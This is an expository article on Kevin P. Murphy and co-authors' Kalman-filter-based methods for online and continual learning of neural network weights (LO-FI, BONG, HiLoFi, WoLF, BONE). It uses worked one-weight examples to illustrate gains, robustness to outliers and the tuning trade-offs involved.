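# Kevin P. Murphy's work on Bayesian online and continual learning for neural networks

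## Background: learning a network's weights one observation at a time

Bayesian online learning trains a model on a stream of data, one example at a time. It keeps a probability distribution over the model's parameters (in a neural network, the weights), updating the distribution after each example and then discarding the example. Because it keeps a distribution instead of a single best setting, every prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

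Kevin P. Murphy, a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind and a former professor at the University of British Columbia, has developed methods of this kind since 2021 with a small group of co-authors. The methods build on the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Murphy and his co-authors use it to track a network's weights.

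Most neural networks are trained in bulk. A developer gathers a large dataset, passes over it many times with gradient descent (a procedure that adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error, by a step size someone has to choose), and then freezes the weights. This works well when the data distribution stays the same, but less well for a recommender system, whose users' tastes shift, or a robot, whose joints wear. In *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023) describe a harder problem, in which labelled examples arrive one at a time and their distribution may change, gradually or abruptly, without warning. The learner does not store past data, so its current beliefs about the weights must contain anything worth keeping from the past.

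### The weights as a moving target

The group casts this as a state-space model, meaning a model in which a hidden quantity changes over time and shows up only through noisy observations. For a spacecraft, the hidden quantity might be its position and the observations a series of angle readings. Here the hidden quantity is the full list of weights, θ, and the observations are the outputs y that arrive with the inputs x. Chang and colleagues let the weights drift:

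θₜ = γθₜ₋₁ + noise of variance q

with γ between 0 and 1, and q zero or more. The noise allows for the best weights today being a little different from the best weights yesterday. The factor γ pulls the weights back towards zero and keeps the drift within bounds: with γ = 1 and some noise, the variance of the drifting weights would grow forever, while with γ below 1 it levels off at q/(1 − γ²). Jones, Chang and Murphy (2024), in *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)*, describe a variant that pulls the weights towards their starting distribution instead of towards zero, so that without fresh evidence the belief relaxes to what it was before training began.

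*Adaptive, Robust, and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Murphy co-supervised, defends this assumption on practical grounds, although nobody believes that a network's weights really drift this way. People choose a network for convenience, without knowing the process that generates their data, and filtering engineers have long known that extra drift noise can compensate for unmodelled errors.

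Filtering then means keeping a belief state (the current approximate distribution over the weights, here a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ) and revising it after each observation by Bayes' rule, with the old belief as the prior. If the model is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter does this exactly, in two steps. The predict step allows for drift in the weights. It multiplies the mean by γ and the covariance by γ², then adds q to each weight's variance. The update step multiplies the error in predicting the new observation by a factor called the Kalman gain and adds the result to the mean. The gain is larger when the weights are more uncertain relative to the observation noise.

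### One weight, worked through

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with y = θx + noise, where the noise has variance R = 1. After the predict step, the weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The input is 1 and the observed output is 2.

The model predicted 0, so the error is 2. The variance of that prediction is 1 + 1 = 2, half from uncertainty about the weight and half from observation noise. The gain is the weight's share of that variance, 1/2 = 0.5. The new mean is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, halfway between the prior mean and the observed value because the two had equal variance. The new variance is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

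(Note that the observed value plays no part in the gain or the variance. Had the output been 200, the mean would have jumped to 100 and the variance would still have dropped to 0.5. One wild reading can wreck the estimate and leave the stated uncertainty looking just as healthy.)

Now keep feeding in observations with input 1 and γ = 1, once without drift noise and once with q = 0.1 added before every later update:

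| Observation number | Gain with q = 0 | Gain with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Without drift noise, the gain at observation n is 1/(n + 1), and the mean is the average of all observations so far, with the prior counting as one extra observation of 0. This is the right behavior for a stream that never changes. Duran-Martin's thesis restates the known result that, for a linear model with no drift, the recursion ends at exactly the weights that ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) would find from the whole dataset at once, even though the recursion discards each observation after using it.

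With q = 0, the learner adapts slowly when the true weight changes. If the weight jumps after 99 observations, the learner needs about another 100 to close half the gap between its estimate and the new weight. With q = 0.1, the predicted variance s settles where s² − 0.1s − 0.1 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.37 and a gain of 0.37/1.37 ≈ 0.27. The learner then closes more than half the gap in three observations. Chang and colleagues' reason for setting q above zero is that the model keeps its "plasticity", the ability to go on learning.

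The drawback is that the estimate never settles. Its variance stays near 0.27 however long the stream runs, and some of the noise in each new observation enters the estimate. de Freitas, Niranjan and Gee (2000), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models for Regularization in Sequential Learning*, explained that in neural networks, more drift noise raises the gain, which makes the filter rely more on recent measurements and become more sensitive to noise and outliers. They tried to estimate q from the stream, raising it when prediction errors were larger than the model implied. But this requires a window of recent errors, and the estimate of q follows noise if the window is short and responds late if it is long. They concluded that without prior knowledge, one can't tell whether a fluctuation is a real change or noise.

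Duran-Martin found the same trade-off when fitting a quadratic curve whose three coefficients jumped at random moments. With q near zero, the filter stayed close to its old estimates, and with a large q it could overreact to noise. The trade-off is less clear for large networks, where Chang and colleagues report that q = 0 with γ = 1 can also work well in practice on changing data. The table above therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to choosing q.

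### Two aims under one name

With q = 0.1, an observation from ten steps back has about 1 per cent of the weight in the current mean. The filter is designed to forget old observations. Whether that is a fault depends on the learner's purpose, and "continual learning" covers learners with two rather different purposes.

In much of the continual learning literature, the goal is for a network to learn new tasks while still performing well on earlier ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on a new task wipes out what the network learned on an earlier one. Duran-Martin's thesis similarly describes online continual learning as training a model that performs consistently on past and future data. In studies of retention, researchers also usually tell the network when one task ends and the next begins.

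Chang and colleagues instead aim to predict the next observation well. The learner may never see data from the old distributions again, so performance on them matters less, and the paper states that catastrophic forgetting is not its focus. The natural measure is one-step-ahead error, the error in predicting each observation just before the learner trains on it. A demand forecaster may benefit from forgetting last decade's buying habits, but a household robot still needs to remember how to open doors. A low one-step-ahead error on a changing stream is therefore little evidence that a network has kept its old skills.

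### From one weight to a whole network

A neural network's output h(x, θ) is not a straight-line function of its weights, so Bayes' rule no longer turns one Gaussian into another. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) gets round this by pretending, for the length of one update, that the function is straight. It needs the Jacobian, H: a table with one row per output and one column per weight, in which each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. Near the current mean μ,

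h(x, θ) ≈ h(x, μ) + H(θ − μ)

and H then plays the part that the input x played in the one-weight example. Writing μ′ and Σ′ for the mean and covariance after the predict step, with H taken at μ′, the update is

K = Σ′Hᵀ(HΣ′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

new mean = μ′ + K(y − h(x, μ′))

new covariance = Σ′ − KHΣ′

where K is the Kalman gain. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, supplies the Jacobian. For classification, where the outputs are class probabilities, later versions of the EKF take R from the spread that those probabilities imply.

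The straight line is exact only at the point where it touches the curve. Suppose the one-weight model were y = tanh(θx) + noise, an S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. Starting from the same belief and observation, the EKF again moves the weight estimate from 0 to 1. The straight line gives an output of 1 there, but the actual function gives 0.76. At the next step the slope has fallen to 0.42, and with q = 0 the gain is 0.19, compared with 0.33 for the linear model. Such errors are usually tolerable, but de Freitas and colleagues warn that they can make the EKF diverge.

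The covariance determines the size of each weight's step, taking account of correlations between weights, so there is no separate learning rate to tune. The user still has to choose q and R, and de Freitas and colleagues show that adapting the drift noise is mathematically equivalent to adapting the learning rates, so some of the tuning has moved to the noise settings. The covariance also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, HΣ′Hᵀ + R. The first term comes from uncertainty about the weights and should shrink with more data, while R is noise that more data cannot remove. A system that has to decide whether to try an unfamiliar option needs to distinguish between these two sources of uncertainty.

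The obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix, which has P² entries for a network with P weights. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Chang and colleagues estimate that a full update takes on the order of P³ operations because it requires inverting the covariance matrix. For the same network, that would be 10¹⁸ operations per observation. De Freitas and colleagues give a lower figure, about P² multiplications per output. The estimates differ because the gain formula above inverts only a small matrix with one row per output. Even the lower figure is too slow for a large network on a fast stream, and both approaches need the same memory for the covariance matrix.

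### How the line of work developed

The EKF goes back to the Apollo programme, where it estimated a spacecraft's path from measured angles between celestial bodies. Singhal and Wu proposed it as an alternative to backpropagation for training neural networks in 1988 or 1989 (later papers give both dates). Others, including Puskorius and Feldkamp in 1991, soon looked for approximations to the covariance that needed less computation. Both the state-space view and the concern about computation therefore predate the work of Murphy's group.

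According to Duran-Martin's acknowledgements, the current work started during the 2021 Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with open-source projects, when Murphy asked, "Did you know you can train a neural network with a Kalman filter?" The first result, published that December, was *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy, 2021), which applied the EKF to contextual bandits. In these problems, an agent sees a situation, picks an action and learns only that action's reward. The agent chose actions by Thompson sampling, in which it drew one set of weights from its current beliefs and took the action that looked best under them. The EKF agent used a constant amount of memory, whereas the strongest competing method on the standard benchmark had to store all past data and retrain on it to avoid catastrophic forgetting.

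To make that practical, the three authors confined the weights to a subspace spanned by a small number of directions, d, which they either learned from early data or picked at random. The filter then tracks d numbers instead of P, and its memory grows as d² + Pd. They ran it on networks of about a million weights. The weights can move only along those d directions, a restriction that the next paper dropped. The 2021 method added a small amount of drift noise for numerical stability; by 2023, its purpose was to keep the network able to learn.

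The next paper, by Peter Chang, Duran-Martin, Alex Shestopaloff, Matt Jones and Murphy, introduced LO-FI, which tracks all the weights but compresses the inverse of the covariance. Two more papers followed in May 2024. In one, Jones, Chang and Murphy introduced BONG, which derives a family of such updates from a single rule. The other, *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, presented WoLF, a filter that gives less weight to suspicious observations. It was written by Duran-Martin, Altamirano, Shestopaloff, Leandro Sánchez-Betancourt, Jeremias Knoblauch, Jones, François-Xavier Briol and Murphy. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt, Shestopaloff and Murphy introduced BONE, a framework for combining ways of handling changing data, in 2024. According to the dblp bibliography, it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

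HiLoFi, which treats a network's last layer more carefully than the rest, appeared in *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), by Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt, Álvaro Cartea and Murphy. The paper is now titled *Martingale posterior neural networks for fast sequential decision making*, and *A Predictive View on Streaming Hidden Markov Models* (2026) cites it under that title.

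The work has since continued without Murphy, partly as criticism. In *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026) argue that filters like WoLF can handle occasional outliers but not a model that is wrong throughout, because if every observation looked like an outlier, the filter would ignore them all. They also criticise ordinary Bayesian updating because its uncertainty can shrink even when the model is wrong. In the one-weight example with q = 0, the variance falls as 1/(n + 1) however badly the model fits the data. They instead score the whole belief state by how well it predicts the next observation, so in the static case the uncertainty shrinks to zero only if the model is right.

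## Derivations that make the updates affordable

The least computationally demanding way to shrink the EKF's covariance matrix is to keep one variance per weight and discard the correlations. Peter Chang, Murphy and Jones presented two filters of this kind at a workshop in 2022. Both linearise the network as the EKF does, then replace the full Gaussian with the diagonal one that minimises the KL divergence between them (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). The result depends on which distribution comes first in the formula. One order gave a new filter, the variational diagonal EKF, and the other gave a filter that Puskorius and Feldkamp had published in 1991. Both take time and memory proportional to P, the number of weights.

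An observation usually constrains several weights jointly. If the output is θ₁ + θ₂, observing it reduces uncertainty about the sum but not the difference, and a diagonal filter can't represent this because it stores only one variance per weight. Chang and colleagues attribute the diagonal filters' slower learning to this loss of information. Their 2023 method, LO-FI, keeps the main correlations with computation still proportional to P.

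### LO-FI: a compressed precision matrix

LO-FI works with the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, because there a new observation is simply an addition:

new precision = Σ′⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H

For a network with C outputs, C columns of length P are enough to write the added term. LO-FI therefore stores the precision as

Σ⁻¹ = Υ + WWᵀ

where Υ is diagonal, with one number per weight, and W has P rows and L columns. The user chooses L, the rank.

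Each cycle begins with drift. In covariance terms this means multiplying by γ² and adding q, but LO-FI never forms the covariance. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a diagonal-plus-low-rank matrix, gives the same result directly:

Υ′ = (γ²Υ⁻¹ + qI)⁻¹

W′ = γΥ′Υ⁻¹WB, with BBᵀ = (I + qWᵀΥ′Υ⁻¹W)⁻¹

This step involves no approximation. With γ = 1 and q above zero, both parts shrink, so old evidence counts for less.

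Next, LO-FI appends the new observation's Jacobian, scaled by the noise, to W′ as C extra columns, giving a wider matrix W̃. For a linear model with one output and R = 1, the new column is the input x, so Chang and colleagues describe W as a generalised memory buffer. It holds a compressed trace of each example after the learner discards the example itself.

The mean update needs the Kalman gain, which has a second form that suits precision matrices. Write S for HΣ′Hᵀ + R. The earlier formula for the gain then gives Σ′Hᵀ = KS, and for the new covariance Σ,

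ΣHᵀR⁻¹ = (Σ′ − KHΣ′)HᵀR⁻¹ = KSR⁻¹ − K(S − R)R⁻¹ = K

In the one-weight example, the new variance was 0.5 and H and R were both 1, so the gain is again 0.5. For LO-FI, the Woodbury identity supplies the new covariance:

Σ = Υ′⁻¹ − Υ′⁻¹W̃(I + W̃ᵀΥ′⁻¹W̃)⁻¹W̃ᵀΥ′⁻¹

Apart from the diagonal Υ′, the only matrix to invert has L + C rows, which is 20 for rank 10 and ten classes. A program can apply the factors to the prediction error one after another without building a P × P matrix.

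W̃ now has C too many columns. A singular value decomposition rewrites it as perpendicular directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the precision. LO-FI keeps the top L directions and adds the diagonal part of the others' contribution to Υ′. This preserves every diagonal entry of the precision matrix, so only the off-diagonal entries have errors. Because LO-FI updates the mean before this compression, the errors affect only the updates for later observations.

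A case with two weights shows what goes missing. Give each weight a prior variance of 1, with R = 1, no drift and L = 1. The first output is θ₁ + θ₂, which puts the column (1, 1) into W. The second is half the difference, ½θ₁ − ½θ₂, which adds the column (½, −½). The two are already perpendicular, so LO-FI keeps the longer one, (1, 1), and adds the other's diagonal contribution of ¼ to each entry of Υ, making it 1.25. The resulting variances, both of which started at 2, are:

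| Quantity | Exact filter | LO-FI, L = 1 | Variational diagonal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| θ₁ − θ₂ | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

The diagonal filter (LO-FI with L = 0) assigns equal uncertainty to the sum and the difference, although the data constrain the sum much more. With L > 0, LO-FI correctly assigns less uncertainty to the sum, but it exaggerates the gap.

(Chang and colleagues present LO-FI as minimising a KL divergence at each step. With L above zero, the rule for Υ doesn't quite do that. In this example, with W fixed, the minimising value is about 1.43 rather than 1.25. They derive the condition that the true minimiser meets and leave an efficient way of solving it to future work.)

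Chang and colleagues' main test network has 648,010 weights, in two hidden layers of 500 units and an output layer for ten classes. Its full covariance matrix would have about 4.2 × 10¹¹ entries and take up 1.7 terabytes at four bytes each, while Υ and W with L = 10 together hold about 7 million numbers and take up 29 megabytes. The update takes on the order of P(L + C)² operations, or about 2.6 × 10⁸ for this network, most of them in the singular value decomposition. Once C is larger than L, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of outputs. With 1,000 classes and the same number of weights, the formula gives 6.6 × 10¹¹. Chang and colleagues also derived a faster update, with an operation count proportional to PLC, but dropped it because it performed no better than the diagonal filters.

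SLANG (2018) and L-RVGA (2021) had already used the form Υ + WWᵀ, but both estimate their updates from random samples of the weights. LO-FI linearises the network to get a closed-form update.

### BONG: one gradient step per observation

Jones and colleagues reach the same updates from a different direction, by treating each one as an optimisation problem. Let q′ be the belief after the predict step and q a candidate for the new belief. The online variational loss is

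loss(q) = average over q of [−log p(y | x, θ)] + KL(q ‖ q′)

The first term is small when the weights that are likely under q predict y well. The second grows as q moves away from q′. If q could be any distribution, the minimiser would be the exact Bayesian posterior, but if q has to be Gaussian, it is the Gaussian closest to that posterior. For a neural network, there is no formula for this Gaussian, so the usual approach is to run an inner loop of many gradient steps for every observation.

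BONG takes a single step from q′ and omits the KL term. Omitting it doesn't change that step, because the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when q = q′, so its gradient there is zero. The term would only start to have an effect at a second step, which BONG never takes. The new belief stays near the old one because BONG starts from the old one and stops after one step.

The step follows the natural gradient, meaning the gradient rescaled by the geometry of the distribution being fitted. Shifting a mean by 1 barely changes a Gaussian with variance 100, but it moves one with variance 0.01 by ten standard deviations, and the rescaling allows for this. With ψ for the numbers that describe the belief and F for the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as they change, the update is

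ψ = ψ′ + F⁻¹ × gradient of [average over q′ of log p(y | x, θ)]

BONG uses a step size of 1 because this makes its update match Bayes' rule exactly in conjugate models of the exponential family, a broad class (Proposition 4.1). A prior is conjugate to a model of the data if Bayes' rule always returns a posterior from the same family as the prior. For example, the belief about a coin with an unknown bias can be described by two numbers, χ heads out of ν tosses, which include some imaginary tosses that represent the prior. If the belief is 3 heads in 5 tosses and the next toss is a head, Bayes' rule changes it to 4 in 6. BONG makes the same change by adding the observation y to χ and 1 to ν. With a step size of ½, it would count each toss as half a toss.

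In these models, log p(y | θ) is θy − A(θ) plus a constant, where A is a fixed function and, for the coin, θ is the log-odds of heads. The natural gradient with respect to (χ, ν) is the ordinary gradient with respect to the averages of θ and −A(θ). The average log-likelihood is y times the first average plus 1 times the second, plus a constant, so the gradient is (y, 1) regardless of the current belief.

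That last property fails for a neural network. In slides presenting the method, Jones and colleagues note that the exact minimiser obeys the same equation as BONG, except that it averages over the new belief, which the learner doesn't have yet, while BONG averages over the old one. The gradient is the same under both beliefs in a conjugate model but generally not in a network, and the proposition doesn't bound the resulting error. Jones and colleagues offer the proposition as motivation and otherwise rely on experiments.

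For a Gaussian belief, the BONG step becomes

new precision = Σ′⁻¹ − average curvature of log p

new mean = μ′ + Σ × average slope of log p

One can get the averages by sampling many sets of weights or by linearising. Proposition 4.2 shows that two ways of linearising give the same slope, HᵀR⁻¹(y − ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction, and the same curvature, −HᵀR⁻¹H. The older method, from Ollivier and from Tronarp and co-authors in 2018, approximates the predicted class probabilities as linear in the weights and treats the labels as Gaussian. The new one instead linearises the network's raw scores, before they become probabilities, keeps the correct likelihood for class labels, and evaluates everything at the mean.

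A yes/no classifier whose only weight is the log-odds of "yes" predicts 0.5 when that weight has a mean of 0. Then R = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and H is also 0.25. If the answer is "yes", the formulas give a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of −0.25, which match the derivatives of the true log-likelihood. The EKF for classification therefore doesn't depend on the odd assumption that labels are Gaussian. It still depends on a straight-line approximation, and agreement between two such approximations isn't evidence that either is accurate.

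Putting these values into the Gaussian step gives the precision and gain formulas of the previous subsection. The choice of belief then decides which filter comes out:

| Form of the belief | Operations per observation | Method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | CP² | EKF, in its 2018 form for classification |
| Diagonal | C²P | Variational diagonal EKF (2022) |
| Diagonal plus low-rank | (L + C)²P | LO-FI (2023) |

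The last row includes a compression step that is not part of the BONG rule. There is no known efficient way to invert the Fisher matrix for a belief described by μ, Υ and W, so Jones and colleagues take the step as if the covariance were unrestricted, then compress the result with a singular value decomposition, as LO-FI does.

They also derive an update that takes less compute because it avoids the full Jacobian, replacing the curvature with minus the outer product of the slope with itself. The argument for this replacement assumes that the model is correct, and the update can behave badly on an outlier. If the output in the one-weight regression example is 200, the slope is 200 and the precision jumps from 1 to 40,001. The mean moves only to 0.005, but the posterior is now tightly concentrated around that value.

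Jones and colleagues describe BONG as a special case of Khan and Rue's Bayesian learning rule (2023), which applies natural gradients to the variational loss and recovers many standard optimisers, including Adam. Khan and Rue had already observed that a single step of size 1 reproduces conjugate updating. Jones and colleagues claim as their own the recognition that a single step makes the KL term unnecessary. They also credit Lambert and co-authors (2021) with the full-covariance Gaussian update, and Lyu and Tsang (2021) with a formally equivalent rule for a different problem. Removing the KL term changes nothing in a one-step version of the Bayesian learning rule, so BONG differs in practice only from versions that iterate. Its larger contribution is probably the set of 80 algorithms, including several older filters, that Jones and colleagues lay out by combining four update rules, four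 approximations to the curvature and five descriptions of the belief.

### HiLoFi: more detail in the last layer

LO-FI uses the same L columns for the whole network. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2025) treats the last layer separately. A regression network's output is a weighted sum of the features that the hidden layers compute, so it is exactly linear in the last layer's weights. The paper's HiLoFi method keeps a full covariance matrix for those weights and a low-rank one for the hidden layers, and ignores correlations between the two groups.

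In the first version of *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, HiLoFi predicts the output and computes one Jacobian for each group of weights. It then calculates the variance of the prediction error by adding the contributions of the last layer, the hidden layers and the observation noise, and uses this total to compute a separate gain for each group. HiLoFi includes the drift noise when it computes the gains but, to save time, leaves most of it out of the covariances it stores.

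With D_ℓ weights in the last layer, D_h in the hidden layers and rank d, an update takes on the order of D_ℓ(D_ℓ + C)² + D_h(d + C)² operations. This is manageable when the last layer is small. In LO-FI's 648,010-weight network, the last layer has 5,010 weights and by this count would alone require about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly 500 times LO-FI's total at rank 10. For such cases the paper includes a variant, LoLoFi, that also compresses the last layer.

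HiLoFi compresses the covariance, whereas LO-FI compresses the precision. LO-FI's diagonal term leaves the weights some uncertainty in the directions it drops. HiLoFi's low-rank covariance has no diagonal term, so it assigns zero variance to every direction it omits, as if the weights were known exactly there. Drift noise in the gain still lets the hidden weights move in those directions. Without that noise, they would be confined to the d directions set at the start, as in the group's 2021 subspace method.

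HiLoFi has a proper predictive distribution but no proper posterior, because a Gaussian with zero variance in some directions has no density over the weights. The variance of a predicted output is the sum of the two groups' contributions and R, which is positive whenever R is. Duran-Martin and colleagues therefore define the method through its predictions, following work on "martingale posteriors", which builds Bayesian uncertainty from a sequence of predictive distributions instead of from a prior and a likelihood. For Thompson sampling, the agent draws a reward for each action directly, without sampling weights.

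A proper distribution can still have the wrong width, because the reward draws, as defined, include the observation noise. Suppose an agent knows that two actions have average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with R = 1. If it draws the two rewards independently, it will pick the worse action about 47 per cent of the time, however much data it has. An agent that sampled weights and compared average rewards would stop exploring once it knew these averages.

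The first version also proves a bound on the error that one HiLoFi step introduces into the covariance. The bound sums contributions from the neglected drift noise, the discarded directions of the hidden-layer covariance, and the missing correlations between the two groups. It applies to the linearised model, so it excludes the error from linearising the network, and it doesn't cover the error accumulated over a stream. Setting the drift noise to zero makes the bound smaller but, according to the paper, may make the learner worse.

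### What still needs tuning

LO-FI's update contains no learning rate, and in that narrow sense Chang and colleagues are right that it "does not require step-size tuning". But the user still has to set the strength of the prior, as well as q, γ and, for regression, R.

These settings act much like a learning rate. In the one-weight example, a prior variance of 100 would make the first gain 0.99, and a prior variance of 0.01 would make it 0.01. Later gains depend on q relative to R. Multiplying the prior variance, q and R by the same factor changes the stated uncertainty but leaves every gain the same. Choosing their ratios therefore amounts to choosing a learning-rate schedule, and Chang and colleagues compare these settings to a standard network's regularisation and learning rate.

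The prior for a network also expresses little real knowledge. If all the weights started at zero, the gradients would vanish and learning would never begin, so Chang and colleagues centre the prior on a random draw from a standard initialiser. They then choose its strength and the other settings by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses the results so far to choose the next trial. The search minimises the loss on a validation set for static data, and the average one-step-ahead loss for changing data. Tuning on changing data therefore takes one pass through a stream for every candidate setting, although the final learner makes only a single pass. Chang and colleagues implemented a running estimate of R from recent prediction errors, but left online estimation of the other settings to future work.

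Jones and colleagues tune the prior variance for every method they compare. The competing methods also need a learning rate, so BONG has one fewer hyperparameter to tune. HiLoFi has separate drift settings for the last layer and the hidden layers, and the HiLoFi paper lists the method's reliance on hyperparameters as a limitation.

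## Proofs and models for outliers and changing data

In the one-weight example, a single reading of 200 can badly distort the estimate because the gain does not depend on the size of the error. Under Gaussian noise of variance 1, such a reading is extremely unlikely unless the weight is far from its current estimate, so the filter moves the estimate a long way.

### WoLF: less weight for surprising observations

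WoLF, the weighted observation likelihood filter, relies on generalised Bayes. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the old belief by the likelihood p(y | θ), which is the same as multiplying it by exp(−loss) with −log p(y | θ) as the loss. Generalised Bayes keeps the formula but lets the user choose another loss:

new belief ∝ exp(−loss(θ)) × old belief

WoLF's loss is the usual one scaled by a weight:

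loss(θ) = −W² log p(y | θ)

Here W² is a single number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the matrix W in LO-FI) that falls as the prediction error grows. The update is ordinary Bayes when W² = 1, and the observation has no effect when W² = 0.

With Gaussian noise, scaling the log-likelihood by W² is equivalent to dividing the noise variance R by W². Duran-Martin and colleagues prove this for linear models in Proposition 3.1, so WoLF is a Kalman filter that assigns a higher noise variance to surprising observations. It needs no inner loop, whereas several older robust filters iterate on every observation. The same substitution works in the EKF, and therefore for neural networks.

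Their main choice of weight is the inverse multi-quadratic,

W² = 1/(1 + error²/c²)

where c is the error at which an observation counts for half. The alternative is a hard threshold, which gives full weight to errors up to a cut-off and none beyond it. In the one-weight example (prior mean 0, prior variance 1, R = 1), with c = 4 and a hard cut-off also at 4, the new mean is:

| Observation | Ordinary filter | WoLF, inverse multi-quadratic | WoLF, hard threshold |
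|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.16 | 0 |

With the inverse multi-quadratic weight, no single observation can move the mean by more than about 1.41, and extreme ones hardly move it. The weight also loses some information from good data, so after an observation of 2, the variance is 0.56 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the weight.

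Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge precedents for the idea. West derived an equivalent update for the mean in 1981 by assuming noise with very heavy tails, and Meyr and Spies proposed something like the hard threshold in 1984. The paper also gives a more conventional derivation for the version of the soft weight that measures errors in units of the noise. This derivation assumes that each observation has its own unknown noise level, then plugs in the most probable level while ignoring the filter's uncertainty about θ.

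That omission can matter early in training. If the prior variance were 100, good observations would typically miss the prediction by about 10. A hard cut-off at 4 would reject roughly 69 per cent of them, just when the filter has most to learn. The soft weight works much better. For an error of 10, it gives a gain of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary filter.

### What the robustness theorem covers

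Duran-Martin and colleagues measure robustness by replacing the latest observation with a corrupted one and computing the KL divergence between the resulting belief and the original. They call this divergence the posterior influence function. A filter is outlier-robust if the function stays bounded however extreme the corruption.

By Theorem 3.2, the ordinary Kalman filter and the EKF have unbounded influence, while WoLF's influence is bounded if W and W²|y| are both bounded. The second condition requires W² to fall at least as fast as 1/|y| as the size of the observation, |y|, grows. Both weights above meet these conditions.

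Suppose the true observation in the one-weight example is 2. Replacing it with 100 gives an influence of 2,401 for the ordinary filter and 0.58 for WoLF with c = 4. WoLF's influence is highest, at about 4.8, when the replacement is only moderately wrong, at around −6.

The theorem concerns one corrupted observation, with the earlier ones held fixed, so it doesn't limit the damage from a long run of corrupted observations. For a network, it applies to the linearised model. Bounded influence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a filter that ignored all its data, with W = 0 throughout, would satisfy both conditions.

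Duran-Martin and colleagues list four limitations of WoLF. It is not robust to outliers in the hidden state, and it assumes that R is known, that the covariance of the drift noise is known, and that the belief has a single peak. The first is probably the most serious for online learning, because an outlier in the hidden state is a sudden change in the weights that fit the data.

### Faulty reading or real change?

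The first large error looks the same whether it comes from a broken sensor or from a change in the world, and WoLF gives it less weight in either case.

Suppose the one-weight filter with drift noise q = 0.1 has settled at a mean of 0 when the true weight jumps to 10. If we leave out the observation noise for simplicity, the ordinary filter closes half the gap in three observations, while WoLF with c = 4 takes seven. If the true weight jumps to 100 instead, the ordinary filter still takes three, but WoLF takes more than 60 because it gives less weight to observations with larger prediction errors.

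The hard threshold is worse. After a jump to 10, it rejects the first observation, which leaves its prediction unchanged, so it rejects the next one too. Drift noise keeps widening the belief, but this doesn't help because the threshold doesn't depend on that width.

A larger c speeds up adaptation, but the furthest an outlier can move the mean grows in proportion to c. No value of c avoids this tradeoff, because a single observation doesn't show whether it is an outlier or the start of a real change. Later observations usually do, because a faulty reading tends to be isolated, while a real change persists. A learner can use this if it keeps considering both explanations for a while.

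### BONE: five choices

Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, give a general recipe for learners that can do this. BONE asks the designer to make three modelling choices and two algorithmic ones:

1. A measurement model: the network, and the loss that scores its predictions.
2. An auxiliary variable that describes how the data are changing. A common one is the run length, the number of steps since the last changepoint (the moment of an abrupt shift).
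3. A conditional prior: the belief about the weights just before the update, given the auxiliary variable. For a run length of zero, this might be the belief the learner had before training.
4. An algorithm that updates the belief about the weights for each value of the auxiliary variable. The EKF, LO-FI and BONG all fit here.
5. A rule for weighting the possible values of the auxiliary variable against each other.

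The learner's prediction is then the weighted average of its predictions under each value. WoLF modifies the loss in the first choice, so a designer can add it without altering the model of change.

The second choice largely determines how much computation and memory a method needs. The number of possible run lengths grows by one at every step. A variable that records which past examples belong to the current regime makes it possible to recognise an old regime when it returns, but its number of possible values doubles at every step. Practical versions keep only the K most probable values, each with its own belief about the weights. For LO-FI's 648,010-weight network at rank 10, each extra value would take about 31 more megabytes.

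Duran-Martin and colleagues describe 20 earlier methods in these terms, starting with Kalman's 1960 filter. Some methods don't fit, because they don't separate the model of change from the model of the weights. BONE is a way of organising and combining methods, and the paper has no proofs about which combination predicts best.

### Drift, learned forgetting and resets

Constant drift, as in LO-FI, is the simplest option. It needs no auxiliary variable and adds the same noise at every step, however quickly the data are changing.

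A different Google DeepMind team proposed learning the rate of forgetting from the stream. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, apply a Kalman filter to the last layer of a network, whose earlier layers can be frozen or trained by gradient descent. Before each update, the belief becomes

mean: γμ

covariance: γ²Σ + (1 − γ²)σ²I

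where σ² is the prior variance of each weight. At γ = 1 the learner keeps everything, and at γ = 0 it returns to the prior. Unlike LO-FI's γ, this one changes over time. When a label arrives, the learner takes a gradient step on γ, in the direction that would have made the label more probable, and only then updates the weights.

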